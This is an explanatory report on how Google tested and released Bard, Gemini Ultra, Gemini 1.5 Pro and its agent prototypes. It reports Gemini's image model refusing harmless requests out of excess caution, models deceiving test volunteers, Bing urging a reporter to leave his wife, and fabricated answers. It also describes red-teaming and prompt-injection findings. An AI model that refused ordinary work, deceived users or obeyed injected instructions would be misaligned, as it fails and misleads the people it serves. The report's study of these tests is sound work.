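In April 2023 Bloomberg published an investigation based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former Google employees. Insurance Journal reprinted it as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). One employee who tested Bard before its release called it "a pathological liar". Another said its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee wrote to an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

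These complaints are selected, and Bloomberg's article doesn't say how often Bard gave terrible answers. With 80,000 people putting questions to a chatbot, some were bound to get them. Some employees also told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. The complaints do show that the staff testing worked in one respect, because it found serious faults weeks before the launch and thousands of people at Google saw a warning about them.

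In March, members of Google's responsible innovation group, which checks products against the company's AI principles, also submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready and could cause harm. Jen Gennai, who led the group, overruled it, according to people familiar with the matter. The New York Times separately reported that two employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch that month; the blog post *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* reproduces the passage. They may well be the same reviewers who submitted the evaluation.

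Gennai disputed Bloomberg's account of her part in it, saying that the decision was not hers alone. She said she added risks to the reviewers' list and passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who decided on "a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesperson, said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that apply its principles.

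The two accounts could both be entirely true if Gennai forwarded the list of risks but dropped the conclusion that Google should wait. In her statement, she does not deny that her team had found Bard unready, or that Google launched it anyway. An outsider would need to see what the senior leaders received to tell whether they knowingly accepted a risk. They did if they read the reviewers' own recommendation and rejected it, and accepting risks is part of their job. If they read only a list of problems with proposed remedies, nobody had clearly put the choice to them.

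Bloomberg's sources also said that the standard for release had shifted before the testing began. Google scores its products for readiness in several categories. At a meeting in December 2022, after the company had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, Gennai told her group that some compromises might be necessary. Child safety would still require a score of 100%, but for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough. She had a reasonable point, since no language model will ever be perfectly fair, but a minimum score does little to hold back a product if managers can lower it when a competitor gets ahead.

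### Stopping a launch or adjusting it

Testing could, at least formally, have stopped Bard's launch, because a group of senior leaders received a list of risks shortly beforehand and had the authority to refuse. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, had already said in February that Google had hesitated to put Bard in a product because it was not "really ready".

Even so, Google was unlikely to hold Bard back. On the day he let the first testers in, Pichai promised a public release within weeks, so Google had more or less committed itself before it had any results. He did not name a date or say what Bard had to achieve first. Staff responsible for the safety and ethics of new products told Bloomberg they had been instructed not to obstruct or try to kill the generative AI tools. Google's share price had also fallen, Microsoft's chatbot was already in use, and Google's employees were openly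 asking about the company's strategy.

The public launch on 21 March was more cautious than the one Pichai had promised. People in the two countries had to sign up and wait, and Google would not disclose how many it planned to admit. Bard had its own website, separate from Google's search engine. Google warned users in a pop-up window that Bard was an experiment and would not always get things right. Users could often choose from several drafts, and a "Google it" button helped them check an answer. Google also capped the number of exchanges in a conversation.

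It is hard to tell how much of this came from testing. Microsoft had already put a similar cap on Bing after the chatbot compared one reporter to Hitler and urged another to leave his wife. Google later said that its own cap was meant to protect quality and accuracy and to prevent Bard from seeming like a person. Its testers may have run into the same trouble, but the idea could also have come from news coverage in February 2023.

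The cap also does nothing about the errors that had worried employees most, such as potentially fatal scuba advice, because a chatbot can make them in its first reply, not only after a long conversation. For those errors Google relied on the disclaimer and the search button. The disclaimer, quoted in Fortune (2023), stated that Bard "may display inaccurate or offensive information". This was accurate, but it didn't help users identify which statements were dangerous. The search button was more useful, provided that users doubted an answer enough to press it.

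Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided in December that the public might forgive the faults of new products if the company called them "experiments". The label was accurate, since Bard was plainly unfinished, but it also helped Google release Bard with errors that might otherwise have been reasons for delay, because users had been told to expect them.

A serious argument for launching anyway was that people already had ChatGPT and Bing, which made similar mistakes, so holding Bard back would not have protected them from bad chatbot advice. Some employees also believed that Google should release new technology to the public as soon as possible, because feedback would improve it faster. Pichai made a similar case on 21 March, when he warned staff that "things will go wrong" and said users' feedback was critical. This argument is stronger for questions about houseplant names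 than for questions about medicine or diving, where the feedback may come from someone who has already been hurt, or not come at all.

Testing continued after the launch. By May, Google had moved Bard from the version of LaMDA that the trusted testers had tried to a more capable model, PaLM 2, and had changed Bard in response to feedback from American and British users, according to Google's *What's ahead for Bard*. The testers' findings about the guardrails and the design would have carried over to the new model, but their findings about which facts Bard got wrong may have been out of date within two months. In July, Google invited thousands of frequent users to a group on the chat service Discord, where they could talk directly to the team behind Bard. Bard later moved to Google's Gemini models.

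### The later start in Europe

Data protection issues delayed Bard's release in the European Union until July 2023. They involved Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads supervision of Google's use of personal data in the EU, and had little to do with the trusted testers.

Google wrote that it had consulted policymakers, privacy regulators and other experts before it expanded Bard to 40 languages and to international audiences, and Doshi repeated this to the Senate. Neither statement names the Irish regulator or lists any changes Google made at a regulator's request. Both mention a privacy notice and a setting that lets users store or delete their Bard activity, but describe them as ways of explaining the product to users and do not connect them with Europe.

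The delay is therefore poor evidence of how well Bard worked. People in Britain, which had left the EU, had been able to sign up for it since March.

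## Gemini Ultra and the two months of further safety work

On 6 December 2023 Google announced Gemini, a family of models in three sizes, built to compete with OpenAI's GPT-4. Pro, the middle one, went into Bard that day, and Nano, the smallest, began running on Google's Pixel 8 Pro phone. Google held back Ultra, the largest, for more safety checks and training. Selected outsiders tried it in the meantime, and subscribers got it on 8 February 2024.

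### A launch without the largest model

Bard users in more than 170 countries and territories could use Pro in English immediately, and developers got it a week later. But Ultra had Google's best results. Pichai and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote in *Introducing Gemini* (2023) that Ultra beat the best previous results on 30 of 32 academic tests. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 90.0%, just above the estimate for human experts.

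*Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023), the technical report Google published with the launch, gives the details behind that score. Ultra reached 90% by writing out its reasoning 32 times for each question and choosing the consensus answer if enough attempts agreed. GPT-4 scored 87.3% when Google tested it the same way. With a simpler method, in which the model sees five sample questions and then answers once, Ultra scored 83.7% and GPT-4 86.4%. Which model was ahead therefore depended on the method, and hardly anyone outside Google could try Ultra to judge for themselves.

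Google said it was waiting so that it could complete "extensive trust and safety checks", including red-teaming by trusted outside parties, and refine the model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the latter, people compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the main model is trained to produce answers that the separate model scores highly.

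The second reason is only partly about safety. Developers also use this training to make a model more helpful, better at following instructions and more pleasant to talk to, and Google would have wanted those improvements even if Ultra had been harmless. Google did not say how much of the wait each kind of work accounted for.

In the meantime, "select customers, developers, partners and safety and responsibility experts" would get Ultra for early experiments and feedback. Ultra would also power Bard Advanced, a new version of the chatbot. Hsiao (2023) promised in *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini* that a "trusted tester program" for Bard Advanced would start soon, once the safety checks were further along. Google has used a similar sequence since, for example with Gemini 3 Deep Think, which it offered to safety testers before subscribers (Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu, *A new era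 of intelligence with Gemini 3*).

### Who had Ultra early

It was unclear how anyone could join. TechRadar's *Google Bard's biggest AI upgrade so far sees it close the gap* says the site had asked Google when and how people could become testers but had not received an answer it could publish.

On 17 January 2024, when Samsung launched its Galaxy S24 phones, Google Cloud (2024) named the company as one of the first customers to test Ultra. A companion post by Google said Samsung would test the model, so it may not have started yet. Neither announcement describes what Samsung would do with Ultra. Samsung was already using Gemini Pro and Google's image model through Google Cloud, and its early access to Ultra looks more like preparation for its next purchase than a search for harms.

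Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was another early user. He wrote in *Google's Gemini Advanced*, an article in his newsletter One Useful Thing, that he had used the model for more than a month, so he had it by early January at the latest. Mollick takes no money from AI companies and does not show them his articles in advance. He called his impressions "tasting notes" rather than test results, partly because an AI may have trained on the questions in a standard test. The article came out around the time of Ultra's release, too late to inform any public discussion of whether the model was ready.

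Google later gave more detail about its outside testers in a revised version of the technical report, though it did not name any of them. The Gemini Team's account distinguishes these groups:

| Outside testers | Number | How Google found them | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist groups | "A small set" | Chose them for their expertise | Tested the developer version of Ultra over several weeks for dangerous capabilities and social harms |
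| Priority users | 120 | Not disclosed | Used the chatbot and gave feedback, in some cases through long interviews |
| Power users | 50 | Through an outside vendor | Tested the chatbot across a range of areas |
| Security testers | Not disclosed | Through a partner agency | Tried to get round the chatbot's rules, trick it with planted instructions and find faults in its interface |

The 170 priority and power users were far fewer than the 10,000 people Google had invited to test Bard a year earlier. Google described the priority users as "power users, key influencers, and thought-leaders", a description that would fit Mollick. Such people can give detailed feedback, and their audiences are useful to a company about to sell subscriptions. Google asked them about safety, coding, accuracy and the chatbot's personality, but did not report their findings.

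### From a list of risks to a test

Google's safety process for Ultra began with an impact assessment. A team at Google DeepMind listed the good and bad uses it could foresee, from summarising documents to surveillance, and the lab's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the assessment. Another team assessed the finished products. Google designed its tests around these assessments, so the tests could easily miss a risk that nobody had thought to include.

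The model assessments covered text, image and video inputs, all with text as the output. None covered a model that generates images.

The council also set targets for the evaluations in areas such as child safety, according to the Gemini Team's original report. Because a model can miss a target, this is one of the few parts of the process that could clearly delay a release. Google did not publish the targets or how close Ultra came to meeting them.

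Google next ran two kinds of internal evaluation. Gemini's developers ran development evaluations throughout training to see whether the model was improving. A separate group ran assurance evaluations at major milestones, keeping its questions from the developers and giving them only broad conclusions. Otherwise, if the developers learned that Ultra had failed on a question about making a firebomb, they could train it to refuse that question, and it would pass the next test while still answering a slightly different one.

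For text, Google wrote hostile prompts in 12 languages. The Gemini Team found that Ultra and Pro were about equally safe and had the most room to improve on medical advice and harassment. When testers paired a nasty picture with a leading question, the models at first wrote captions that broke Google's rules, but they did much better after extra training. With video, the models were weakest on hateful and dangerous content.

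Google described all of these results in words, without giving the rate at which Ultra broke the rules before or after the extra training. This part of the revised report contains few figures. One is a near-zero score on a test of stereotyping, where zero means no bias in either direction, but Google did not attribute the score specifically to Ultra.

In tests for dangerous capabilities, Ultra could solve entry-level hacking exercises but struggled with longer ones that needed planning. The models sometimes deceived or influenced volunteers in conversation. Agents built on the models were not close to succeeding at most of the tasks that would help an AI gain resources or improve itself. For biological, radiological and nuclear risks, specialists judged the models' answers to 50 hostile questions in each field. For chemical risks, Google automatically scored the models on more than 360 questions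 about hazardous chemicals. Google concluded that the models were unlikely to give out information that would lead to catastrophe.

Google published Ultra's score on a test of school mathematics, 94.4%, but not its score on the chemical questions. It may have had a good reason to be vague about weapons, but that reason doesn't apply to harassment or bad medical advice.

### Trying to break it

Google also had a red team, which included some outside experts, attack the model. For each exercise, the team invented an attacker with a goal and a level of skill. The least skilled attacker knew little about code or prompts but was willing to spend several hours on the attack. Simple tricks worked on early versions of the model, which complied with requests that promoted violence, self-harm or dangerous substances. The Gemini Team reported that this finding allowed Google to fix the problem in later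 versions.

That is the clearest documented change from the testing, although Google did not say how often the tricks worked before and after the fix, or whether an employee or an outsider discovered them. In a second kind of red-teaming, testers examined how the model's failures affected different groups of people. They found weaknesses in Ultra even when they made little effort to provoke them, and more when they tried hard. Google wrote that it was still working on these.

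Employees tested the consumer chatbot on a much larger scale. Tens of thousands tried it in the first 14 hours and produced about 100,000 queries. Only about 190 answered a survey, and 11 took part in research interviews. A group of 164 employees in 24 countries, trained in this kind of testing, submitted just over 1,400 queries or conversations, about nine each.

The outside specialists worked with a copy of Ultra that Google had saved in December 2023. They could question it through a chat window or send it large batches of prompts, but they could not inspect its inner workings or training data. Google advised them on what to cover, and each group designed its own tests and wrote its own report. They tested Ultra for the ability to copy itself without human help, knowledge useful in making weapons, hacking skills, and social problems such as bias and false information.

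Some groups could turn down the safety filters, which are separate programs that block harmful requests and replies. Google wanted most of the testing done with the filters on, so that testers would see what an ordinary user sees. This is a reasonable way to judge a product but a worse way to judge the underlying model, because a filter that blocks a dangerous answer also hides from the tester that the model produced it.

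Google did not publish these groups' findings, even in summary. Hassabis said at the launch that Google would share the results of the outside red-teaming with the US government, so officials may have seen results that the public has not.

### How Google tried to fix the faults

Much of the repair work was further training. Google listed about 20 types of harm and collected requests likely to provoke each one, some written by its own experts and others generated by language models. To produce many of the good answers Gemini would learn from, Google gave a model a version of its content rules and had the model revise its own replies to comply. Google trained Gemini on the improved answers, applied human feedback to similar requests, and repeated the evaluations.

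An example in the Gemini Team's revised report shows the intended effect. A user asked for a credible-looking web page claiming that the Earth is flat. An older version of Bard wrote one, including a claim that a wall of ice surrounds the edge. A version running on Gemini Pro explained that the Earth is not flat and suggested that anyone making a parody should label it clearly. The newer answer is more responsible but also much preachier.

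This example, like much of the evidence that the repairs worked, is about Pro. The Gemini Team's December report compares Pro before and after training for accuracy, which cut the share of factually wrong answers from 7.9% to 3.4%. It has no matching figures for Ultra. Google promised in a footnote to add more detail before making Ultra generally available.

Google also found that safety training on text requests did little to prevent harmful answers to requests that combined text with an image, so it had to create separate examples for those.

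### Other explanations for the delay

Journalists had been reporting delays to Gemini since before Google announced it. According to The Information's *Google Delays Release of Gemini AI That Aims to Compete With OpenAI*, Google had told some cloud customers they would have it by November 2023, then told them to wait until the first quarter of 2024. The article's sources described a large model that Google was still finishing and a team under pressure to make it at least as good as GPT-4, and did not blame safety checks. Outside developers had already tried smaller versions.

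In early December, The Information reported another postponement. One person told the publication that Pichai had called off launch events in California, New York and Washington after Google found that Gemini did not reliably handle some non-English questions. Two people said the public debut had moved to January. The events were for politicians and policymakers, according to 9to5Google's *Google delays Gemini launch from next week to January*. On 4 December, The Information updated its article to say that Google was now planning an online preview that week, which might ease pressure from investors to show that it could catch up with OpenAI.

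SiliconANGLE (2023) suggested that the staggered release might explain the confusion. If people inside Google heard that Ultra was coming in the new year, they could easily have described it as a delay to Gemini. This would explain the January date but not the cancelled events.

The language explanation comes from one anonymous source, but Google's later behaviour partly supports it. Pro launched in Bard in English only. By February, Bard offered Pro in more than 40 languages but Ultra only in English. Ultra may well have had trouble with other languages, but Google released it in English without waiting to solve that problem.

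A model that misunderstands Japanese questions will also be harder to make safe for Japanese users, so a manager could honestly call the same fault a quality problem or a safety problem. Google's researchers noted that hate speech in Japanese differs from hate speech in American English partly because it has different targets.

Other observers thought the timing was about competition. In November, Pichai had said at a public event that Google was "focused on getting Gemini 1.0 out as soon as possible" and making it competitive. On launch day, Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, complained that Google had answered ChatGPT with a product comparable to one OpenAI had released a year earlier, while the model that could compete was still weeks away. Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini* assessed Pro similarly but repeated Google's safety explanation for Ultra without questioning it.

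The two explanations are compatible because they concern different dates. Competition is a good explanation for why Google announced Ultra in December, when almost nobody could use it. The announcement let Google publish scores above GPT-4's and show investors progress. The delay until February is better explained by unfinished work. Google had not yet evaluated Ultra on audio when it published the December report, for instance, and simple tricks fooled early versions of the model.

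Google does appear, from its own account, to have tested Ultra during those weeks, but it is harder to show that the testing determined the release date. Google had told its cloud customers to expect Ultra in early 2024 before the specialists received their copy of the model in December, so it might have come out in February even if they had found nothing. Google's stated reason would be easier to believe if the company had named a result that Ultra had to achieve before release.

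The delay does not seem to have done Google lasting commercial harm. By May 2026 its chatbot had 900 million regular users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). Google's slowness had made its peers doubt that it could do much of anything.

### What subscribers got in February

Google renamed Bard as Gemini on 8 February, and the planned Bard Advanced became Gemini Advanced. Access to Ultra cost $19.99 a month after a two-month free trial, in more than 150 countries and territories. Google's *Bard becomes Gemini* states that the company carried out "extensive trust and safety checks, including external red-teaming" before the launch and refined the model further. It also directs readers to the updated technical report, so subscribers got the detail Google had promised in December only on the day they got the model.

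Developers and cloud customers had to keep waiting. Pichai told them in Google's *The next chapter of our Gemini era* that they would hear more the following week. One of The Information's sources had guessed in November that Google would use Gemini to strengthen its consumer products before giving the large model to outside developers, and for Ultra this was right. That order makes commercial sense because it gives Google's own chatbot a head start. It also makes sense for safety, because Google controls the chatbot's filters and design, whereas a developer can build almost anything.

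Google mentioned further training and the fix for simple tricks, but it did not publish a comparison of the model it showed in December with the one people bought, so it is hard to say how they differed. The December scores don't help much with this because Google made one version of Gemini for chatting and another for developers. Subscribers used the chat version, but the main academic results in the revised report are for the developer version or the model before its final training.

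The outside safety testers also worked on different versions. According to the Gemini Team, the specialists in weapons and hacking had the developer version, while the influencers, power users and security testers had the chatbot. The two versions share the same underlying model and similar safety training, and Google's employees tested both for hacking ability and chemical knowledge. Still, the specialists' work was less direct evidence about the chatbot, the first product to reach the public.

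In its December report, Google had shown Ultra producing pictures by itself, including a design for a green yarn avocado with a pink seed. The February chatbot instead used a separate model, Imagen 2, to produce pictures.

### The image failure

Google had added image generation to the chatbot about a week before it released Ultra. Later that month, users began to share odd results. Fortune (2024) reported that the chatbot showed America's Founding Fathers as people of colour when asked for pictures of them, and that some users could not get it to produce a white man at all. Requests for greater historical accuracy could make the pictures less accurate. A former Google engineer called it "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist, and Elon Musk called the chatbot racist. Google at first argued that showing a wide range of people was generally good, but admitted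 that the historical pictures were wrong. It then stopped the chatbot from making pictures of people.

On 23 February, Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had adjusted the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

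Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* describes how the first fault could arise. Chatbots such as Gemini can rewrite a user's request before an image model receives it. If someone asks for a picture of a doctor, the chatbot might add that the doctor is a woman, or Asian, so that users around the world do not all receive a picture of a white man. OpenAI had done much the same with its own image model. Such additions work well for doctors, but they make a picture of a US senator in 1800 historically inaccurate.

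The checks Google had described for Ultra largely did not cover this kind of failure. Ultra did not draw the pictures, and the model assessments covered only written output. The specialists who spent weeks with the December copy could have tested it perfectly without finding the problem with the images of the Founding Fathers. Raghavan stressed that the chatbot was separate from Google's underlying models.

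The separation is a weaker excuse for the product tests. Google assessed Gemini Advanced as a complete product, including its filters and interface, and by then the product included picture generation. The Gemini Team described product tests on hate speech, dangerous content and medical advice, during activities such as searching for information and creative writing, but did not mention requests for pictures. Some of the tens of thousands of employees may have made such requests anyway, but Google has not reported any results from them.

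Google had considered both overcorrection and unhelpful refusals, at least for text. Its stereotyping test used a scale from reinforcing a stereotype to countering it, so a model that overcorrected would have scored badly. Its researchers also wrote that a refusal can be harmless but still useless to the person asking. Similar tests for pictures would have needed only some requests with a definite historical answer and a count of how often the chatbot refused ordinary requests.

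A few trusted testers with an interest in history would probably have found the first fault in an afternoon. They might have missed the second, excessive caution, if Raghavan is right that it developed over time. Google's earlier experiments didn't help either, because AI Test Kitchen had let users generate only images of cities and monsters. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before Google turned pictures of people back on, but he did not say who had tested the feature the first time.

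## The million-token context window of Gemini 1.5 Pro in private preview

On 15 February 2024, a week after Google began selling access to Gemini Ultra, it announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, a smaller model that performed about as well and needed less computing power. Its million-token context window let it take in far more material at once than any rival on the market. Google let a limited group of developers and business customers try this window in a private preview. It had attributed Ultra's delay mainly to safety checks, but this time it wrote mostly about speed and computing power.

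### What fits in a million tokens

A context window is the amount of text, audio or video that a model can take in at once. Developers measure it in tokens, which are small pieces of data such as parts of words. The window has to hold the user's request, any files that come with it and the conversation so far, so a chatbot with a small window can lose track of what the user told it earlier.

Gemini 1.0 had a window of 32,000 tokens. The programmer Simon Willison, who had access to the preview, listed the previous records as 200,000 tokens for Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and 128,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Willison (2024) noted in *The killer app of Gemini Pro 1.5 is video* that the comparison is rough because companies divide text into tokens differently. A million tokens has since become ordinary for Google. Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese technology site DoNews that Gemini 4 Argon has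 a window of about that size, which its input, reasoning and answer must share.

Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *Our next-generation model* that a million tokens could hold 700,000 words, 30,000 lines of code, 11 hours of audio or one hour of video. Willison's experiments roughly confirm the video figure. He filmed his bookshelves and worked out that the model processed one frame per second, at about 258 tokens a frame, so an hour of video, or 3,600 frames, would take about 930,000 tokens.

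In *I Spent a Week With Gemini Pro 1.5* (2024), Dan Shipper, the head of the media company Every, describes testing the context window on Chaim Potok's novel *The Chosen*. The book was too long for ChatGPT, which split it into chunks, searched them and passed only the most promising ones to its model. This was enough to find one line of dialogue, but it worked less well for summarizing the story so far, because nearly every page is relevant to a summary. ChatGPT's summary was vague, while Gemini, which read the whole book, gave a much more detailed one.

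### From a limited group to all developers

Google announced a standard context window of 128,000 tokens for the eventual wider release of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The preview group could use up to a million, and Google had tested ten million in its own research. The researchers had originally aimed for only 128,000, until one of them, Nikolay Savinov, suggested a million. According to *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024), he said that ten million was already close to the "thermal limit" of Google's chips.

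Developers could sign up on AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models, while companies had to ask their Google Cloud account team. Fortune (2024) reported that Google was also inviting selected cloud customers. On its developer forum, Google said it was admitting people gradually "due to high demand" and would email them when their turn came. Google did not say how many people it admitted.

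Google widened access quickly. On 28 March it was starting to let developers call the model from their own programs (Willison, 2024, *llm-gemini 0.1a1*). Developers on the forum had asked for this. On 9 April Konzelmann and Li (2024) announced a public preview in more than 180 countries, 54 days after the private one began. Willison (2024), in *Gemini 1.5 Pro public preview*, reported that the waitlist was gone and developers got 50 free requests a day. As far as he could tell, the offer left out Britain and the rest of Europe.

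On 14 May Google opened a waitlist for a two-million-token window. *Gemini 1.5 Pro updates, 1.5 Flash debut and 2 new Gemma models* (Velloso and Woodward, 2024) reported that the million-token version was by then available in more than 200 countries and territories. Google ended the waitlist on 27 June and gave all developers the larger window, as announced in *Gemini 1.5 Pro 2M context window, code execution capabilities, and Gemma 2* (Kilpatrick, Basu Mallick and Kofman, 2024).

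### Hiding a needle

A large context window is useful only if the model can use what is in it. Google's main evidence that Gemini 1.5 Pro could do this was a test called "needle in a haystack", in which a tester hides one short statement in a long text and asks the model to find it. Pichai and Hassabis reported that the model found the statement 99% of the time in inputs of up to a million tokens.

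Google published more results in an updated technical report in May, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed in *The Gemini 1.5 Report*. The model found 99.7% of the needles at a million tokens and 99.2% at ten million. In the video version, the needle was text shown on screen for a single frame. In the audio version, it was a spoken keyword, which the model found every time in up to 107 hours of recordings.

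Google also tried hiding 100 needles at once. According to *The One and a Half Gemini*, Mowshowitz's article on the February announcement, Jeff Dean said that Gemini 1.5 Pro beat GPT-4 Turbo at this and that its performance stayed fairly steady up to a million tokens.

The basic test measures whether a model can find a statement in a long document, which is much easier than understanding the document. The statement is always there, so the test cannot show what the model does when it is missing. Shipper found out by accident when he asked Gemini to search his reading notes for an anecdote to open an essay. It produced a fitting one about Henry Luce, the founder of *Time*, but readers later pointed out that it was made up.

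Ethan Mollick, who had also tried Ultra early, devised a harder test. He planted two anachronisms in *The Great Gatsby* and asked several models to find them, which requires some knowledge of the 1920s as well as recall of the text. GPT-4 missed them, while Claude found them but invented others. Gemini found both and also flagged a "Swastika Holding Company", which turned out to be in Fitzgerald's original. Other users got worse results, including a summary of a long video that got the final outcome wrong.

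Customers can also get a smaller context window than the model supports. *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (Simons, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Google was advertising a million-token window to subscribers of its more expensive plans, while some users complained that their chats lost earlier context well before that limit.

### Learning Kalamang from a book

Google's other main demonstration was translation of Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. The model reads reference materials in its prompt and then translates new sentences. The materials include a grammar book, a word list and 375 pairs of sentences in Kalamang and English, according to *Cartridges* (2025), a later paper that used the same test. Without them, the model's translations were close to random, so any skill it showed had to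 come from the prompt.

Dean reported a chrF score of 58.3 for translation into Kalamang, compared with 57.0 for a person who had learned from the same materials and 45.8 for the best earlier model. The chrF score measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference translation.

The lead over the human is too small to mean much. As Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, each direction of the test had only 50 short, easy sentences, and chrF ignores word order. Google also asked the human learner, who was not fluent, to rate the model's translations alongside their own.

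Aycock and colleagues then investigated which parts of the book helped. They separated its example sentences from its grammar explanations and gave each to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, because Pro was too expensive. Their scores take word order into account, so they can't be compared with Dean's.

| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|---|
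| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples with word-by-word notes | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but account for nearly all of the benefit. A prompt with only about 800 tokens of example sentences scored 38.9 for translation into Kalamang, better than the whole book. Mowshowitz noticed that the second half of the book added almost nothing in Google's own results.

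Gemini impressively learned to translate some Kalamang from a prompt, but the test is poor evidence for the value of a very large window. The whole book was too long for the 128,000-token window of Meta's Llama 3.1, but the examples fit easily. Pro may have used the book's explanations better than Flash did, though Aycock and colleagues found no sign that models with long windows could use such explanations well for translation.

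### Why Google limited access

Google gave mostly practical reasons for the phased release. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that engineers were working to reduce latency and the computing power that the full window required, and they warned early testers to expect delays. Google also planned price tiers from 128,000 tokens to a million, but let testers use the full window free during the preview. Google (2024) told developers that the phased release would let it keep fine-tuning the model and get their feedback.

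These reasons are believable. Shipper found that many requests took a minute or more. Testers paid nothing, so each one also added to Google's costs. When Google began charging in April, the price was $7 per million tokens of input, so a prompt that filled the window cost about $7, not counting the output. A lawyer who asked ten questions about a file that size, sending it again each time, would have paid about $70. In June Google introduced context caching, which reduces such bills by letting developers send a file once and reuse it.

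Google probably opened the public preview before the model was fast. Queries still took between 20 seconds and a minute at that point, according to Sumability's *Google Unveils Massive New AI Model Gemini 1.5 Pro* (2024), a brief news summary. Charging for heavy use may have mattered more than speed in the decision to open access, because a price limits demand without a waitlist.

In February, Pichai and Hassabis said Google had carried out "extensive evaluations" of the model for harmful content and bias, but was still developing tests for the new long-context abilities, which the preview group could already use. Mowshowitz wrote that the safety section of the accompanying technical report gave no further details of the evaluation methods.

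The May report contained much more detail. In Google's tests of whether the model could spread and sustain itself without human help, the model completed 56% of the intermediate steps but no full task. Google found nothing alarming in its tests of the model's hacking ability or its knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The outside specialists found only marginal gains in hacking ability.

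Some of the risks involved the long context window. Google found that longer inputs made it easier to extract text the model had memorised in training, though such attacks worked only about 0.17% of the time and mostly yielded harmless text. Mowshowitz also concluded from Google's figures that Gemini was highly vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. A thousand-page input offers many places to hide them. He credited Google for publishing these results but thought its safety test for long inputs was unrepresentative.

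By the time Google published all this, developers in more than 180 countries had had access to the million-token window for about a month. Konzelmann and Li's announcement of the public preview covered new features and did not mention any safety results. The outside tests may still have influenced the decision privately, but the public record fits the simpler explanation that Google widened access as it became able to serve and charge more people.

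### What the preview changed

Preview users mostly liked the model. The developer Sully Omar praised its memory in a post and said the only things missing were "latency + cost". Mowshowitz noted that he saw the post because Hassabis had shared it, so it was hardly a random sample. Willison was astonished by how many books the model recognised, including one almost entirely hidden behind a squirrel, but the model also listed a book he didn't own.

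Google fixed some faults during the preview. Willison had trouble uploading videos at first, but wrote on 21 February that the team was fixing bugs and had added support for another type of video that morning.

Google made larger changes in the spring. Konzelmann and Li said three additions in April answered "top developer requests". One was a setting that makes the model reply only in JSON, a format other software can read. In February, Willison had asked for JSON and got an ordinary list. In May, Google added two more features that it said were based on feedback, one of which extracts frames from videos.

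In *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents*, Hassabis (2024) wrote that user feedback about latency and cost had also "inspired" a new model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, the smaller and faster model that Aycock and colleagues later used. Google trained it with distillation, which transfers the most important knowledge of a larger model, in this case 1.5 Pro, to a smaller one. The makers of Dot, a personal assistant app, found that Flash did some tasks about as well as more expensive models for less than a tenth of the cost.

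"Inspired" may be too strong. Google already knew in February that the model was slow and costly to run, and by May public users were also giving feedback, so it is impossible to tell how much the private testers contributed. Still, Google linked more specific changes to outside feedback for Gemini 1.5 Pro than it had for Bard or Ultra, and all of these changes made the product faster, cheaper or easier to build with.

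Complaints about the safety filters seem to have had less effect. Google's filter at first blocked a response to Willison's second video, of his cookbooks, because it rated the content likely to be dangerous. He suspected that the word "cocktail" was the cause. Turning the filters down did not help, but the model complied after he told it to "go on". He warned that longer inputs would set off the filters more often because they contain more words. In May, Mowshowitz still found Gemini far too restrictive and said it did not explain its refusals.

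## Project Astra and Project Mariner in testers' hands

On 14 May 2024, Hassabis introduced Project Astra, a Google assistant that could watch through a phone's camera and talk about what it saw. Its name comes from "advanced seeing and talking responsive agent". In December, Google showed Project Mariner, which could click and type in a web browser on a user's behalf. Google called both research prototypes and gave them to trusted testers first.

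Earlier testers had mostly risked getting a bad answer. Astra could film strangers without their consent, and Mariner could spend its user's money. Google described safeguards against some of these harms but has published little about how well they worked. By May 2026, it had moved parts of both systems into other products and shut down Mariner.

### How Astra keeps track of a room

Processing video takes time, so Astra does much of it before the user asks a question, which shortens the wait for an answer. According to Hassabis, it continuously encodes video frames, turning them into numbers the model can use. It combines these with the user's speech in a single timeline of events, which it stores for quick lookup.

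In Google's promotional video, the demonstrator asked where she had left her glasses, and Astra, which had seen them on a desk a few seconds earlier, told her. The September 2024 version of Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* web page stated that Google had filmed its demonstrations in real time and in continuous takes.

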